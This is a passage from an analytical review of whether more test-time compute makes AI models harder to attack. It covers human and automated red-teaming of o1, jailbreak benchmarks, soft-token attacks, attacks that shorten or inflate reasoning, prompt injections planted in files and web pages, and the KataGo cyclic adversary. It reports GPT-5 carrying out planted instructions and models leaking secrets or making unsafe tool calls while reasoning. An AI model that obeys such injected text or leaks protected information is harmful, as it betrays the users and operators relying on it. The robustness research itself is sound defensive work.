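OpenAI also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of requested compute. They tried to make it break the company's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism or self-harm, and expert human judges assessed the results. The testers didn't know which level they were attacking. The researchers randomised the order of the levels and rotated testers between batches to test each level against a variety of tactics.

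The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each of the five levels. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels, so they tested each level with 80 prompts that had worked at another level.

| Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average attempts per successful new attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

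The average number of attempts measures how hard it is for a person to break the model at a given compute level when they can see its replies and change tactics. This is closer to the best-attack curve for an attacker with a person's skill and patience. The success rate of transferred prompts measures how often existing attacks still work when compute changes. A developer needs this rate to judge the danger from prompts already in circulation, but it could fall to zero while new attacks remained just as easy to find.

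Here both measures improved with compute, but at different levels. New attacks took about twice as many attempts at level 5 as at level 1, with no clear change from level 2 to level 4. The transfer rate fell mainly between levels 1 and 3 and barely changed after that. New attacks took 45% more attempts at level 5 than at level 3, so the transfer rate alone would understate the gain in robustness between those levels.

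These differences are uncertain because there were few successes. If each average comes from 20 successes and the attempts were independent, the 95% interval is about 7 to 18 attempts at level 1 and about 15 to 37 at level 5. If the true difficulty were the same at both levels, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. The difference between levels 4 and 5 could easily be chance. Attempts by the same person probably weren't independent, which would make the intervals wider.

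The levels in the transfer test also faced different sets of prompts. Level 1 faced prompts that had worked at levels 2 to 5, while level 5 faced prompts that had worked at levels 1 to 4. If attacks that beat a model with more compute are generally stronger, level 1 faced the stronger set, which could explain some of the decline. Suppose it explained the whole decline, so that compute made no difference and each prompt's chance of working at another level depended only on the level where testers found it. Prompts from level 1 would then need an impossible success rate of −18% to produce the percentages in the table. The mix of prompts therefore probably doesn't explain the whole decline, although samples of 80 are too small to rule that out.

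Some of the transfer failures may also be due to chance, because a model's responses vary from one try to the next and the testers selected prompts that had succeeded at least once. Suppose a prompt works on 25% of tries at every level. It could enter the collection after one success and then fail 75% of the time at other levels, even though the change in compute had no effect on it. Without retests at the original level, the 64% to 81% failure rate among transferred prompts doesn't show how many attacks the change in compute defeated.

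### Harmful requests and unclear rules

StrongREJECT is a benchmark of harmful requests and known jailbreaks. OpenAI tried 60 of its requests, each with 35 jailbreaks from research papers and social media. It then averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of responses to each request, as if the attacker already knew which jailbreaks worked best on that request. These scores improved almost steadily as the models used more compute.

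The attack program, by contrast, succeeded within a few attempts at every compute level. It started from the same kind of harmful request but could rewrite it freely. The many-shot attack's success rate also showed no clear decline with more compute. It was less than 5% on the original requests, but up to 25% when the researchers put them in the past tense.

OpenAI attributes these results to unclear policies and grading. Many of the requests are for information that also has legitimate uses. The attack program soon learned to remove the harmful intent, for example by turning a request for help with hiding something dangerous into a general question about online privacy. The grader compared the victim's answer with the original harmful request, so a helpful answer to a harmless question could count as a successful attack. Longer reasoning wouldn't prevent this, because the harmless question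 gave no grounds for refusal.

OpenAI supports this explanation with examples, and one of them is convincing. When asked how people plagiarised in the past, the model described copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation, which a teacher might also explain to students. But a few examples can't show how many of the successful attacks drew harmless answers. To find out, human judges could assess each answer against the request the model actually received. The explanation would hold if more compute reduced only the real violations.

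The human testers' results partly fit this explanation. Expert judges assessed their attacks, and the model became harder to break with more compute. But the testers still found 20 attacks that worked at the highest compute level, so unclear grading can't account for all the successes against models that reason longer.

Reasoning may also have little influence on whether a model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open-weight reasoning models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would refuse. Its accuracy was 76% to 88%, giving equal weight to refusals and compliance. When they cut a chain of reasoning short after 20% of its usual length and generated several answers from it, the model nearly always made the same choice about whether to refuse.

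Reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, compared with no reasoning. None of the models became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. If o1 works the same way, extra compute might not help even against requests that clearly break the rules. But o1 is a different model, and being able to predict outcomes early doesn't prove that reasoning is useless, since many requests may be easy to classify from the start. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, also found no clear benefit on harmful requests and, like OpenAI, suggest ambiguity as a reason.

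### Optimised embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Ordinary text can only produce the embeddings of tokens in the model's vocabulary. In the soft-token attack, OpenAI placed arbitrary embeddings in the block that the model should ignore, then used the model's weights to adjust them by gradient descent. An outside attacker couldn't do this through OpenAI's public interface, but the test gives some idea of how much a stronger attack might achieve.

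To train the soft tokens, the researchers first had the model solve problems at several compute levels. They then optimised the embeddings so that the model would produce the same reasoning followed by the attacker's answer. They tested the embeddings on new problems, also at several compute levels. The attack was therefore trained on both long and short reasoning, unlike the KataGo pass attack, which was trained only against a victim without search.

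More compute helped the model resist attacks on nearly all the tasks, but some attacks still succeeded. With no limit on the size of the embeddings, an attack using only a few soft tokens succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Some of these embeddings grew to more than 1,000 times the usual size. Limiting them to the average size of an ordinary embedding weakened the attack, but with enough tokens it still worked well at the compute levels tested. The model was most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy.

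One example shows why longer reasoning doesn't always help. The model solves an algebra problem correctly, notes that it should ignore the marked block and concludes that the answer is 259, but then outputs 42. The soft token changed the final answer without disturbing the reasoning, so more reasoning wouldn't necessarily correct it. An operator who checked only the reasoning would also miss the attack.

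OpenAI suggests that soft tokens might give an upper bound on an attacker's success. In principle, this makes sense for unrestricted embeddings, because they include every ordinary token. The best soft-token attack must therefore do at least as well as the best text attack with the same number of tokens. But gradient descent may not find the best soft-token attack, and OpenAI is less confident that its attack was close to the best when it limited the size of the embeddings. A low success rate in that test could reflect poor optimisation. It also doesn't show how well a much longer text attack would work.

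### Attacks on the amount of reasoning

Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. OpenAI found a prompt that does this and combined it with 64 examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. This "Think Less" attack worked better than an ordinary many-shot attack. It was much more effective against o1-mini than against o1-preview, and it also reduced o1-mini's reasoning more.

A curve based on requested compute can badly underestimate the success rate of an attack that shortens the model's reasoning. Suppose an ordinary attack succeeds 60% of the time when the model uses 500 tokens and 5% of the time when it uses 10,000. An operator who requests 10,000 tokens would expect a 5% success rate, but an attacker who can cut the reasoning to 500 tokens could raise it to 60% without changing the operator's setting.

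OpenAI checked whether its other attacks also worked by shortening the model's reasoning. Most didn't significantly change how much the model reasoned, and some, including the soft tokens with limited size, made it reason longer. The attacks therefore didn't all succeed by shortening the reasoning.

Unusually long reasoning was also associated with successful attacks. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model used the most compute than in cases with median use. OpenAI calls this "nerd sniping" and thinks the model got stuck in unproductive loops.

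This is compatible with more compute helping on average. Suppose 95% of prompts take 1,000 reasoning tokens and the attack succeeds on 10% of them, while the other 5% are more confusing, take 5,000 tokens and the attack succeeds on 40% of them. If the operator then requests more compute, token counts might double and both success rates might halve. The overall rate would fall from 11.5% to about 5.8%, but attacks would still succeed four times as often on the prompts with the longest reasoning.

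Harder questions probably explain part of the association. *OckBench* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models generally use more tokens on problems they solve less often, and that token use varies widely on the hardest ones. But *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among answers to the same question. The researchers generated 20 answers per question with no attack. On mathematics competitions, 63% of one model's shortest answers were correct, compared with 29% of its longest.

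Even this comparison doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes mistakes, because a chain of reasoning that has already gone wrong may take longer to finish. On questions that a model sometimes gets right, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that accuracy was highest when the reasoning was close to the average length for correct answers or slightly shorter. Accuracy fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer than that.

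Attackers can cause long reasoning deliberately. OpenAI's attack program sometimes distracted the victim with unrelated tasks that used up its compute. A later attack, described in *OverThink* (2025), makes models use more reasoning tokens to run up the operator's bill, not to produce harmful output. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) tested another such attack on ten models and made them use six to seven times as many reasoning tokens as on ordinary questions.

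*To Think or Not to Think* (2025), a later paper by other researchers, reports success rates close to 100% for an attack that makes models skip their reasoning. The attack relies on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker plants in the model beforehand, so it requires much more access than OpenAI's "Think Less" prompt.

OpenAI points out that operators can watch for unusually short reasoning, but this may produce many false alarms with newer models. *Reasoning*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that the requested effort is a ceiling for GPT-5.6 models. They may use no reasoning tokens on prompts they classify as easy, even at higher settings. A useful monitor would therefore need to compare the amount of reasoning in each response with the normal amount for similar harmless prompts.

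The same guide shows why requested effort levels can be a poor axis for a success curve. For Mistral's reasoning models, the software converts all six settings from "minimal" to "max" into the same request. A curve across those settings would be flat apart from random variation, because the model's budget never changes. Some older models accept an explicit token limit, but Anthropic and Google have deprecated this option in favour of effort levels. Experimenters often have to request an effort level and then check how many tokens the model used.

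OpenAI's plots mix the two measures. The plot for the "Think Less" attack shows the compute expected from the requested setting, while others show the compute the model used. Some grids have blank cells where too few responses used a given amount, which suggests the researchers grouped responses in those grids by the compute they actually used. Part of a rise or fall in those grids could therefore reflect differences between prompts.

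### How strong were the attacks?

The mathematics results show that more reasoning can defeat attacks that work on the same model when it reasons less. The model's weights stayed the same and the many-shot examples didn't depend on the compute level, so the improvement in the victim is easier to establish than in tests that compare different models. But a better attack might still succeed, since this one wasn't adapted to the extra reasoning.

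The human testers and the attack program could adapt at each compute level, so their results are better evidence about stronger attackers. On the mathematics and rule-following tasks, the attack program also succeeded less often as compute increased. But it had at most 25 attempts and used a smaller reasoning model, so an attacker with a stronger model or thousands of attempts might have found prompts that still worked. The human testers did find such prompts, and they needed only about twice as many attempts per new attack at the highest level as at the lowest.

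OpenAI acknowledges that stronger attacks may exist and that its models can be broken. It tested a limited range of tasks and compute levels, and leaves open whether attack success would approach zero in every setting. The researchers list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack: it can separate instructions from data, clear safety rules exist, it knows those rules, and it applies them correctly to unfamiliar cases. They claim progress only on the last condition, and don't claim to have fully solved it.

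The first requirement is especially important for prompt injection. In the mathematics tests, markers showed the model which text to ignore. Malicious text in a real email or web page has no such markers, and some of the instructions around it may be legitimate. Success on the marked problems therefore doesn't show that a model can tell which text to trust without markers.

The models may also have resisted attacks better only because they became more capable in general. OpenAI argues that greater capability doesn't reliably bring robustness, citing Ren and colleagues, who found that models trained with more compute did worse on jailbreak benchmarks. That makes the benefit of extra reasoning more notable. On the mathematics tasks, though, better arithmetic is hard to separate from better resistance, because a model that solves the problem correctly has also avoided the attacker's answer.

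Outside researchers would have trouble settling these questions on the same models. OpenAI identifies the compute levels in the human test only by number, so they can't calculate how much robustness each doubling of reasoning tokens added. Wu and colleagues also complain that OpenAI gave little detail about how it increased the models' compute. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company withdrew o1-preview from its developer interface on 28 July 2025 and o1-mini on 27 October, so outsiders can no longer use that interface to try stronger attacks on either model.

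## Later tests on language models, where extra compute sometimes fails or hurts

Researchers can set the length of an open-weight model's reasoning directly, rather than requesting an effort level from a company. Wu and colleagues did this with 12 models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. Longer reasoning protected the models' final answers against some attacks, as in OpenAI's tests of o1, but it revealed more to an attacker who could read the reasoning.

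A method called budget forcing controlled the length of the model's reasoning. If the model reaches its token limit, the software ends the reasoning and prompts the model for a final answer. If the model stops early, the software adds the word "Wait" to make it continue. The budgets ran from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

In one test, models had to work on a passage that also contained an unrelated request they were supposed to ignore. QwQ-32B failed to ignore it about 65% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 25% of the time with 16,000. In another test, attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, and their success rate against QwQ-32B fell from about 40% to 20% with longer reasoning. The prompts explicitly told the models to resist such attempts, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped them notice and follow that instruction.

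Some of the improvement may come simply from letting the models finish reasoning. They normally reason at length, so stopping one after 100 tokens may cut it off partway through. To find out whether extra reasoning helps a model in normal use, we would have to compare its usual reasoning length with longer ones.

### When the attacker can read the reasoning

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if malicious or secret text appeared anywhere in the reasoning. For R1-Qwen-14B, the success rate of prompt injections by this measure rose from about 10% at 100 tokens to over 80% at 16,000.

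A model can correct its answer before giving it, but it can't take back reasoning that the attacker has already seen. The chance that a secret has appeared somewhere in the chain can therefore only rise as the chain gets longer. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of revealing the secret, whatever came before it, the chance of a leak within $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. But the risk per token may not stay above a fixed minimum. Once a model's reasoning has firmly settled on keeping the secret, the risk could fall almost to zero, and the curve would level off.

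How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A model can mention an injected instruction in its reasoning, decide to ignore it and answer correctly. Wu and colleagues accept that such mentions are less of a concern, because prompt injections usually aim to change the final output. But a password or dangerous instructions are just as useful to an attacker in the reasoning as in the answer.

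Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the problem if the model can use tools while it reasons, because it may act before it has finished thinking. In a simulation, Phi-4-reasoning made no unsafe tool calls at 100 tokens but made them in about 13% of cases at 8,000. The model had no built-in way to call tools during its reasoning, so the researchers described a format for doing so in the prompt. It may have made no unsafe calls at 100 tokens simply because there was rarely room for a call.

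Attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning too. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

All these curves come from simple attacks that nobody optimised against the models. A stronger attacker might therefore reduce the improvements in the final answers and make the leaks worse.

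### Reasoning about a corrupted image

Extra compute helped o1 much less against misleading images than against text. McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can't use its extra reasoning if it can't make sense of the attacked input. Their RICH hypothesis is that extra compute helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. For example, a model trained on altered images should be better at recognising what such an image shows and at following instructions about it.

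They illustrate this with an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. LLaVA-v1.5, an image-reading model not trained to resist attacks, described the picture as an abstract image of a person swimming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classifying the picture from that description alone, chose "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. A more robust model's description mentioned a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the right one at high effort.

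In their main experiment, McDonald and colleagues compared LLaVA-v1.5 with two related models, FARE and Delta2. FARE's vision encoder, the part that processes images, was trained on slightly altered pictures. Delta2's training was more extensive and used larger alterations. The attacker knew the models' weights and changed the pixels step by step, following the gradient towards a wrong answer, such as "Cube" for a football. The table gives the average number of steps before the attack succeeded, across four images and three questions about each.

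| Model | Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | No added text | Sentence once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16 | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 | Over 100 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

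The benefit nearly disappears for LLaVA-v1.5 at both sizes of change to the image, and for FARE at the larger size. The attacker optimised a new image for each prompt, so reusing an attack built for a different compute level can't explain the higher step counts.

However, the researchers increased compute in an unusual way. They told these models to trust the text over the image and added a sentence containing the right answer, such as "A round soccer ball sits in the grass." They then repeated the sentence to use more compute, rather than having the models reason for longer. For Delta2, two-thirds of the total gain came from adding the instruction and the first copy of the sentence, which gave the model new information as well as more text to process. Going from one copy to five raised the average by only 12 steps, with standard errors of 8 to 10 steps on the two averages.

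When the researchers tested random tokens instead on one image, Delta2's step count rose and fell with no steady trend. The content of the added text therefore seems to matter more than the amount of computation.

McDonald and colleagues also let models write up to 500 tokens before classifying the images designed to fool Bard. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 62% to 73% for Delta2. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by their threshold, but with 200 images, a gain of 6.5 percentage points isn't clearly different from one of 9.5. Two larger models without this protective training support the hypothesis somewhat better. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained 0.5 points on attacked images and 5 on clean ones, while Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained 5 and 10.5.

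The test closest to OpenAI's used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens per image significantly improved its accuracy on attacked images, but only after the researchers trained its vision encoder on altered images.

Models that were more robust to begin with didn't always gain more from reasoning. The encoders trained on smaller alterations were the most accurate on attacked images with a single reasoning token, but the model gained less from further reasoning when it used one of these encoders than when it used one trained on larger alterations. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already secured most of the possible improvement. Some robustness may still be necessary before reasoning can help.

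### Using fewer layers

Some models can also save compute by using fewer layers. A language model normally passes each token through a stack of layers, but the operator of an early-exit model can take the output from an intermediate layer and skip the rest. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, found that attacks succeeded less often at the earlier exits, so the models tested were more vulnerable when they used more compute.

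They attacked versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of 32. The attack used gradients to find text that made the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing when the text was added to a harmful request. The table shows Llama 3's results on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks. It also shows the model's scores on two ordinary tests, MMLU, which tests knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

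| Layers used | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench | MMLU score | HellaSwag score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 4% | 2% | 31% | 52% |
| 18 | 12% | 0% | 61% | 58% |
| 21 | 12% | 12% | 63% | 64% |
| 32 | 28% | 28% | 62% | 79% |

The researchers optimised the attack separately at each exit, so the low rates don't come from reusing text designed for the full model. But the optimisation, which ran for 150 steps at every exit, worked less well at the shallow ones. At layer 15 of Llama 3, the loss levelled off at three times the full model's, so more steps of the same method might add little. A different method could still find a better attack.

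The model was also less capable at the early exits. An MMLU score of 31% is only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four choices, and a model this weak may have difficulty producing a harmful answer even when it doesn't refuse. Lack of knowledge can't explain all of the extra resistance, because the exits at layers 18 and 21 matched the full model on MMLU and still resisted more attacks. They did worse on HellaSwag, though, so weaker language ability might explain part of the difference.

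Between layer 15 and the full model, success for Llama 2 rose only from 36% to 44% on one benchmark and from 46% to 54% on the other. With 50 requests per benchmark, these differences could easily be due to chance.

Depth, reasoning length and search are different kinds of test-time compute. A reasoning model that writes more tokens runs the same network more times and can use its earlier steps, while KataGo uses the same network to evaluate more positions when it searches more. An early exit skips part of the network and uses an extra output block trained for that exit, so it's closer to replacing the victim with a smaller model. The early-exit results therefore don't contradict the evidence that longer reasoning can help.

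### Newer models at different effort settings

*Climbing the Hill* (2026) provides a test of a recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* was a language model that the researchers trained against a series of three OpenAI models ending with Terra. They then used it, without retraining, to write prompt injections at three effort settings. On one benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%.

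The benefit of higher effort also varied between tasks. On tasks involving GitHub, a site for sharing code, the attack succeeded on a single attempt slightly more often at high effort (31.4%) than at low (30.6%). On a second benchmark's tasks in the messaging program Slack, high effort reduced single-attempt success from 63.1% to 51.4%, but reduced success within ten attempts only from 95.2% to 91.4%. Retraining the attacker at high effort might remove these declines.

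For a smaller open model, reasoning made prompt injection more effective. *RedPhys* (2026) reports that injections against Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 54.6% of cases with reasoning off, 66.8% at medium effort and 66.5% at high. The model used similar compute at medium and high effort, averaging 1,958 and 2,080 output tokens, compared with 76 with reasoning off. The test therefore compares reasoning with no reasoning, and doesn't measure what happens when a model reasons for much longer.

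The success rates of three attacks that used altered images barely changed with more test-time compute. One stayed at exactly 25.4%, but in a related test the same model made mistakes in 31.4% of cases with no attack. That constant rate probably reflects the model's ordinary errors rather than an attack that keeps working.

An attacker who can tamper with the training data may be able to make the model's reasoning serve the attack. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), such an attack inserted advertisements about 80% of the time regardless of the reasoning budget. When the goal was to teach the model a false idea, success fell by 12% as the budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the false idea returned at 4,096 tokens and above, which a test that stopped at 2,048 would have missed.

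In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, Anthropic compares prompt injection with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded without the company's additional safeguards.

| Setting | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 17.44% | 7.03% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.41% | 0.56% |
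| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.29% | 0.31% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 4.8 | 6.21% | 7.14% |
| Operating a computer | Opus 5 | 0.39% | 0.54% |
| Operating a computer | Sonnet 5 | 6.04% | 2.25% |
| Browsing the web | Opus 4.8 | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Browsing the web | Opus 5 | 4.30% | 3.70% |
| Browsing the web | Sonnet 5 | 1.01% | 0.93% |

For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the attack's success rate by more than half in coding but raised it by more than three-quarters in the browser. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 38 to 23 out of 40 in coding and rose from 60 to 81 out of 129 in the browser, so a few unusually weak scenarios can't explain the opposite effects.

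The attacks differed too. For coding, an automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios against earlier models. For computer use, it practised directly on the test cases. The browser test used attacks by professional testers. The reversal could come from the attacks, the tasks or both. Most of the differences for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are too small to show much, especially since repeated attempts at one scenario aren't independent.

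### Comparisons between models

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models as agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. Malicious instructions were planted in files and other material that the agents would read, and 26,220 runs were recorded without added defences. For 16 of the models, the paper plots the attack's average success rate against the average number of reasoning tokens. This plot compares different models, so it can't show what happens when one model reasons more.

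A success curve would require testing the same model at several budgets, but each model in this plot reasoned at its provider's default setting. The models also differ in size, training and general ability, any of which could affect both how much they reason and how easily they fall for an attack. Suppose one model uses 500 tokens and fails 10% of the time, while another uses 5,000 and fails 30%. A line between them would slope upwards even if doubling the budget would halve each model's failure rate.

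Nguyen and colleagues give a clearer warning when they count the steps an agent takes to finish a task. Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to be more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50. The comparison covered only 15 models, so the approximate 95% interval is wide, from just below zero to 0.81. Within individual models, the correlation across 21,532 runs was about zero. The study doesn't report a within-model correlation for reasoning tokens.

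Greater ability can help an attacker as well as the user. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of its task and carried them out alongside the requested work. The attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time, and GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Longer reasoning could have a similar effect if it made a model better at carrying out instructions but not at judging whose to follow.

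Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate of the 19 models, at 3.2%, but each run had a spending limit, usually around $1.50, which cut many of this model's runs short. An agent that runs out of money before it reaches or obeys a planted instruction counts as having resisted the attack. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against treating the 3.2% as a sign of robustness. A lower spending limit could reduce the attack's success rate further because the agent would get less done. The 3.2% also depends on how the runs were judged. It came from another language model's judgments, while an automatic check for traces such as altered files gave a rate of 11.4%, although some of those traces may have been coincidental.

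## What extra search costs the defender and the attacker

An operator who gives a victim more compute spends it on every decision, including those that nobody attacks. An attacker spends resources on finding an attack and then on using it. Whether extra compute is a good defence therefore depends partly on how much more it makes the attacker spend, and on how widely each side can spread its spending.

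### The equal-success line

Suppose we fix a success rate $\tau$, such as 50%, and ask how much an attacker must spend to reach it as the victim's budget $b$ grows. In terms of the best-attack curve, the answer is

$$A_\tau(b)=\min\{c : S_c(b)\ge\tau\}$$

Plotting $A_\tau(b)$ against $b$ gives the equal-success line. Experiments can only put an upper limit on it.

If $A_\tau(b)$ grows in proportion to $b^k$, its plot on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope $k$. When the victim's budget rises tenfold, the attacker needs about 3 times the resources if $k=0.5$, 10 times if $k=1$ and 32 times if $k=1.5$. If the slope is below 1, the victim's budget has to grow by a larger factor than the attacker's resources, and the reverse is true if it is above 1.

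Which side uses more compute depends on where each starts as well as on the slope $k$. If $k=1$, an attacker who starts with one ten-thousandth of the defender's compute keeps that ratio at every budget. Even if $k=1.5$, the attacker needs as much compute as the defender only after the defender's budget has grown by a factor of 100 million.

Cells of the same colour in OpenAI's grids form lines of this kind, because they mark combinations with the same success rate. For the attack program on harmful requests, the line is nearly flat because a few attempts were enough at every compute level. For instructions planted in a series of web results, the line becomes nearly vertical at high compute, where extra instructions barely helped. We can't calculate a slope for the human testers because OpenAI numbers the compute levels without saying how much compute each one used.

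### One-off costs and repeated costs

Let $F$ be the attacker's cost of finding an attack and $a$ the cost of each attempt. Let $d$ be the defender's extra cost per decision. If the attacker makes $n$ attempts and has to find $m$ different attacks along the way, while the defender makes $N$ decisions, the totals are

$$\text{attacker: } mF+na \qquad\qquad \text{defender: } Nd$$

Suppose finding an attack takes 1 million units of compute, each attempt takes 1 unit, and longer reasoning adds 10 units per request for the defender. The attacker makes 10,000 attempts in every case.

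| Situation | Requests | Attacks found | Attacker's total | Defender's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% of requests are attacks, one attack reused | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1.01 million | 10 million |
| Every request is an attack, one attack reused | 10,000 | 1 | 1.01 million | 0.1 million |
| 1% are attacks, a new one needed every 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.01 million | 10 million |
| 1% are attacks, a new one needed every time | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 billion | 10 million |

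In the first case, the defender spends about ten times as much as the attacker, mostly to protect requests that nobody attacks. If every request is an attack, the attacker spends ten times as much as the defender. The defender can also make the attacker spend more by blocking each attack soon after it appears. If an attack lasts only 1,000 attempts, the two sides spend about the same.

Attackers can also reuse attacks that other people found. Someone who copies a published attack doesn't have to find it themselves, while each operator of a vulnerable model has to spend its own compute on extra reasoning.

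The totals don't show what each side gets for its spending. Suppose longer reasoning cuts the attack's success rate from 20% to 2%. In the first case, the attacker's spending per success then rises from about 500 units to 5,000, and the defender prevents 1,800 successes at about 5,600 units each. If only one request in 10,000 were an attack, the defender would spend about 560,000 units per prevented success.

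### A 600-visit adversary against ten million visits

The cyclic attack on KataGo is an extreme case of a defender using far more compute than its attacker and still usually losing. The adversary used 600 visits per move and won 72% of its games against KataGo at 10 million visits per move. If each of the adversary's visits runs its own small network once and KataGo's once, the adversary needs about 20 trillion arithmetic operations per move, based on Wang and colleagues' measurements. KataGo needs about 16,000 times as many, or perhaps 8,000 to 13,000 times if it reuses stored evaluations.

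One game that the team's Go expert analysed lasted 298 moves, and KataGo made 149 of them. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so it would need more than six days for a game of that length.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, but it only has to be done once. If we roughly count a day on the consumer machine as one GPU-day, KataGo's search would have used as much computing after about 360 games. That search lowers the adversary's win rate from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 72%, which saves KataGo about one attacked game in four. Each game saved takes about 25 days of computing, and more if KataGo also searches this much in games that nobody attacks.

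Finding an attack that works at high search budgets also took relatively little extra training. After 750 GPU-days of training, an earlier version of the adversary won 64.6% of games against a victim using 4,096 visits. The final version took three times as much training and won 72% against a victim with about 2,400 times as many visits. These figures give only upper limits on the training needed to win 50% of games, but they suggest that the training needed to maintain a given win rate grows far more slowly than the victim's search budget.

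The line rose so slowly because the attack also worked against search budgets it had never trained against. If an adversary has to train at the higher budget and needs as many games as before, its compute rises at least in proportion to the victim's. Wang and colleagues note that the compute needed to generate a training game is proportional to the victim's visits. The cyclic adversary used 14% as much training compute as its victim but less than 2% as many games.

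Tseng and colleagues measured such a case with the atari adversary, which attacked the hardened network v9. Attacking v9 at 1,024 victim visits took slightly more than four times the compute needed at 256, largely because each training game used more compute. The contrast with the original network fits McDonald and colleagues' suggestion that test-time compute helps most when a model is already robust. But this measurement covers only one attack, and a9 later did much better against v9 at high budgets.

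People can reuse the cyclic attack without any computing. The Go expert used it to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a public Go server, a customised version of KataGo. The expert also beat the bot after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

### The price of predicting the victim

The adversary uses little compute partly because it doesn't simulate KataGo's search. If it used A-MCTS-R to simulate $v$ KataGo visits at each of its own 600 visits, it would need roughly $600v$ extra visits per move. With $v=100$, that is 60,000 visits, or 6% of the search of a victim with 1 million visits and 0.6% for a victim with 10 million.

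Simulating the victim's whole search would take the adversary 600 times as much compute per move as the victim uses, whatever the victim's search budget. The two sides use equal compute when $v=b/600$, which is about 1,700 simulated visits against a victim with 1 million.

That would have been enough to correct three of the five mistakes the adversary made in winning positions at that budget. Correcting the other two would have taken 6 and 60 times as much compute as the victim's own search. An adversary could use less compute on average by simulating KataGo only after surrounding a ring. Training a network to predict KataGo's moves would replace most of the repeated computation with a one-time training run.

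### Attack costs as language models grow

Classical computer security measures a system's strength by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this idea to jailbreaks by estimating how much compute an attack needs to succeed on 50% of harmful requests. Each estimate gives one point on an equal-success line for that attack. They varied the victim's size rather than how much it reasons, but a larger model also uses more compute per token.

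Between the 0.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a roughly 15-fold increase in size, the compute needed rose 20-fold for a gradient-based attack and 2.8-fold for an attack that picks from ready-made prompt templates, giving slopes of about 1.1 and 0.4. The gradient attack runs the victim on 128 candidate texts at every step, so most of its 20-fold rise comes from the compute needed to run a larger model, and little from needing more steps. The template attack used less compute at both sizes, so an attacker free to choose between the two would face only the 2.8-fold rise.

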